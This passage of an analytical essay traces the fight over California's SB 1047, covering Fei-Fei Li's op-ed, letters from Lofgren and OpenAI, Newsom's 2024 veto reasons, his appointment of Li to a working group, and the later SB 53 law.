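The rest of OpenAI's case differed from Li's. Kwon did not discuss the shutdown rule, liability or harm to universities. He thought states could regulate bias in hiring and deepfakes while the federal government handled weapons and national security. He also said OpenAI supported the CREATE AI Act, a federal bill to widen access to computing for research. Li had campaigned for such a program since 2019, but Kwon used it as an example of what Congress was already doing. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of his bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

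Other groups wrote directly to Newsom. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren's letter. In a joint appeal, the technology trade association NetChoice (2024) objected that the bill regulated the development of models rather than their misuse, which was closer to Andrew Ng's argument than to Li's. On 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies complained about "untenable liability risks" and kill switches. Li's op-ed had covered both, but the California Chamber had been fighting the bill since April and had criticized the shutdown rule before she did.

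Li's name was useful to these campaigners. An article on Publicnow, a site that carries organizations' press material, listed her under "Leaders in Opposition" with Lofgren and Pelosi. She came first because the list was in date order.

### The legislature passes the bill

The California Legislature passed SB 1047 despite the opposition, by 48–16 in the Assembly on 28 August and 30–9 in the Senate on 29 August. Wiener's office initially announced the votes as 49–15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and 29–9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Members probably changed or added votes afterward, which California's rules allow if the result stays the same.

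The Senate had passed the bill 32–1 in May, so opposition there had grown but was still far from a majority. Newsom now had to decide whether to veto it. Overriding a veto would have taken two-thirds of each house, and the Assembly's 48 votes for the bill were six short.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom rarely comments on pending bills, but he discussed this one at a Salesforce conference on 17 September. He worried that the bill could have an outsized impact and a chilling effect, particularly on open source, and he distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones. Of his public remarks, these most closely resembled Li's op-ed, though they resembled Lofgren's letter just as closely.

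In his veto message twelve days later, Newsom (2024) gave a different main reason. He objected that SB 1047 selected models by their cost and the computation used to train them, without regard to whether they worked in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. A covered model that only helped people write emails would have carried the same duties as one that helped run a power grid, while a small model built for research on dangerous viruses would have had none. Newsom feared that such a law would give the public a "false sense of security".

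Newsom was right that a small, specialized model could be dangerous, but that is a reason to add such models to the law, not to exempt the largest ones. His emphasis on the setting in which a model is used also fits the bill's purpose poorly. The risk that someone will use a model to help build a biological weapon depends mainly on what the model can do. A terrorist can seek that help from an ordinary chatbot at home, with no sensitive data involved and no critical decision for the model to make.

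The table compares Li's arguments with Newsom's message and the three earlier letters.

| Subject of the op-ed | Lofgren, 7 August | Lofgren and Eshoo, 19 August | OpenAI, 21 August | Newsom, 29 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for other people's misuse | Would end open releases | Not discussed | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Kill switch | Would deter entrepreneurs | Not discussed | Not discussed | Not discussed |
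| Open models | The bill threatens them | The bill threatens them | A federal matter | Not discussed |
| Harm to university research | Not discussed | Not discussed | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Size threshold | Not discussed | Not discussed | Not discussed | His main objection |
| Bias or deepfakes | The bill neglects both | The bill neglects fake pornography and scams | States could regulate both | Other bills deal with deepfakes |
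| Public research computing | Supports CalCompute | Supports CalCompute | Supports a federal program | Not discussed |

None of the four documents names Li. Of her objections, only the one about the threshold is prominent in the veto message. Li feared that the threshold would one day cover universities, whereas Newsom feared that it would miss dangerous small models. A law that followed his argument could have covered the developers Li wanted to protect, such as a startup or university laboratory with a specialized biology model. His preference for judging AI by its use was closer to the views of Ng and Wald.

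Newsom also differed from Li on deepfakes. He listed them among the current risks that other bills from that session addressed, the same point Wiener had made in reply to Lofgren. He shared Li's concern about innovation but mentioned it only briefly.

Newsom agreed with the bill's supporters that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that a state law might be justified if Congress did not act. But he wrote that any law had to be based on "empirical evidence and science".

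That condition resembles the House Democrats' argument more than Li's. Newsom described federal guidance as an effort to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", the same seven words Lofgren had used in her letter of 7 August. The shared phrase is evidence that her letter influenced the veto message, and no phrase in the message is equally good evidence that Li's op-ed did. But Newsom's staff could have taken the words from CalChamber, which had also quoted them.

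### Li's appointment and the reaction to the veto

Newsom gave Li a public role on the day of the veto. He said in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024) that she, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes would help the state develop "workable guardrails". Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Chayes was a dean at Berkeley. The three were to analyze the capabilities and risks of the most advanced models and how both were changing.

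The announcement named Li first and called her the "godmother of AI," but did not mention her op-ed or World Labs. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described the group as a task force led by Li, though the governor's office had given all three experts leading roles.

Newsom's choice of one of the bill's best-known critics suggests that he respected her judgment, but he also had an older connection to her institute. In her statement, Li described the work as continuing a partnership between HAI and California under an executive order Newsom had signed in 2023, so he might have turned to Stanford even if she had never written the op-ed.

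Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believed in overseeing "massive corporations". In a statement from his office (2024), he repeated that voluntary commitments were unenforceable and pointed out that Newsom had criticized the bill partly for not going far enough. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Pelosi and other members of Congress who had sought the veto to pass nationally the parts of SB 1047 they had said they supported, starting with whistleblower protections (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

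Lofgren praised the veto in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) and said again that AI safety was a federal matter. Roll Call reported that Andreessen thanked Newsom for rejecting "safetyism, doomerism, and decline".

### How much did Li influence the veto?

The technology industry had more ways to influence Newsom than Li did. Its campaign began months before her op-ed and included investors, trade associations and several of the largest AI companies. Newsom also had an economic reason to listen to the industry. He wrote near the start of his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and the article on Publicnow estimated that workers in an AI-related sector had paid the state about $1.86 billion in income tax in 2023. But the industry was divided. Elon Musk supported the bill,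 and Anthropic thought it would probably do more good than harm.

Because Pelosi and eight other House Democrats opposed the bill, Newsom could veto it without seeming to side only with business. Lofgren also had direct access to him. A Roll Call photograph shows the two sitting together at the Democratic National Convention a few days after she asked for the veto. What they discussed there is not public.

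Newsom's political interests are harder to interpret. Polls favored the bill, and more than a hundred Hollywood figures had asked him to sign it, so a veto was not obviously popular. But he had signed 17 other AI bills within a month, which made it difficult to accuse him of doing nothing. Appointing respected scientists also helped with this, because it let him present the veto as a delay while experts worked on something better.

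Li was especially useful for that purpose because she had opposed the bill while saying that legislation was critical, and she had a scientific reputation that no trade association could match. An opponent who dismissed catastrophic risk altogether would have contradicted Newsom's statement that the danger was real.

The documents show that Li influenced how others argued for the veto, but not that she changed Newsom's decision. Pelosi cited her, business groups promoted her, and Newsom put her in charge of part of the alternative. Without the op-ed, the industry would still have campaigned, and Lofgren would very likely have written much the same letter. Pelosi would have needed another scientific authority, and Newsom might have chosen a different expert.

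The timing of Li's op-ed cannot show that it caused the veto, because many people asked for a veto between its publication and 29 September. Better evidence would be a memo from Newsom's staff discussing Li's arguments, or an adviser's account of a conversation in which those arguments changed his mind. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to say that Li made the veto easier to defend, but not that she caused it.

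### The 2025 report and SB 53

Li's new role led her to address questions that her op-ed had left open. In a December 2024 update, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) said that its work represented the scholarship of its three leaders and not the positions of their institutions. The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. According to *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (California Governor's Office, 2025), the report's recommendations covered basing policy on evidence, balancing transparency against security risks, and deciding how much regulation was appropriate.

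The report was more favorable to some of SB 1047's methods than the op-ed had been. It supported whistleblower protections, outside assessments, a system for reporting incidents and more public information about how companies test and secure their models. It also accepted that powerful AI could cause severe, even irreversible harm without proper safeguards, a subject Li had avoided in 2024.

The report treated training compute as a useful measure for setting thresholds, but said lawmakers should usually combine it with others, such as a model's effects after release. This supports a milder form of Li's complaint. A threshold based on compute and cost alone may be too crude, but it is not arbitrary in the sense of being unrelated to risk.

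Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The California Governor's Office (2025) said the law built on the report's recommendations. SB 53 kept many of SB 1047's transparency rules and dropped most of the provisions its opponents had fought hardest.

| Provision | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same |
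| Additional threshold | Training cost above $100 million | Annual revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes, for the largest developers |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | Yes |
| CalCompute | Yes | Yes |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No |
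| Full shutdown capability | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |

SB 53 left out SB 1047's rules on damages and its kill switch, which Li had expected to devastate open source. It still requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks. To that extent, the law supports Li's claim that a better bill was possible, though she had not described one like it.

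In other respects, SB 53 departed from her views. It kept the compute threshold she had called arbitrary and did not address bias or deepfakes. Its revenue threshold spares small startups the heaviest duties but would not spare Stanford, which takes in billions of dollars a year. A wealthy private university stays outside the law only if its models fall below the compute threshold.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but it cannot test Li's main predictions about SB 1047. She expected open models to suffer because of shutdown and liability rules that SB 53 does not contain. Whether companies keep publishing their models' weights under SB 53 or publish fewer, that would not show what would have happened under SB 1047. SB 53 can test only her broader claim that rules based on a model's size restrict innovation, and many of the open-weight models that universities and startups use are too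 small for the law to cover.
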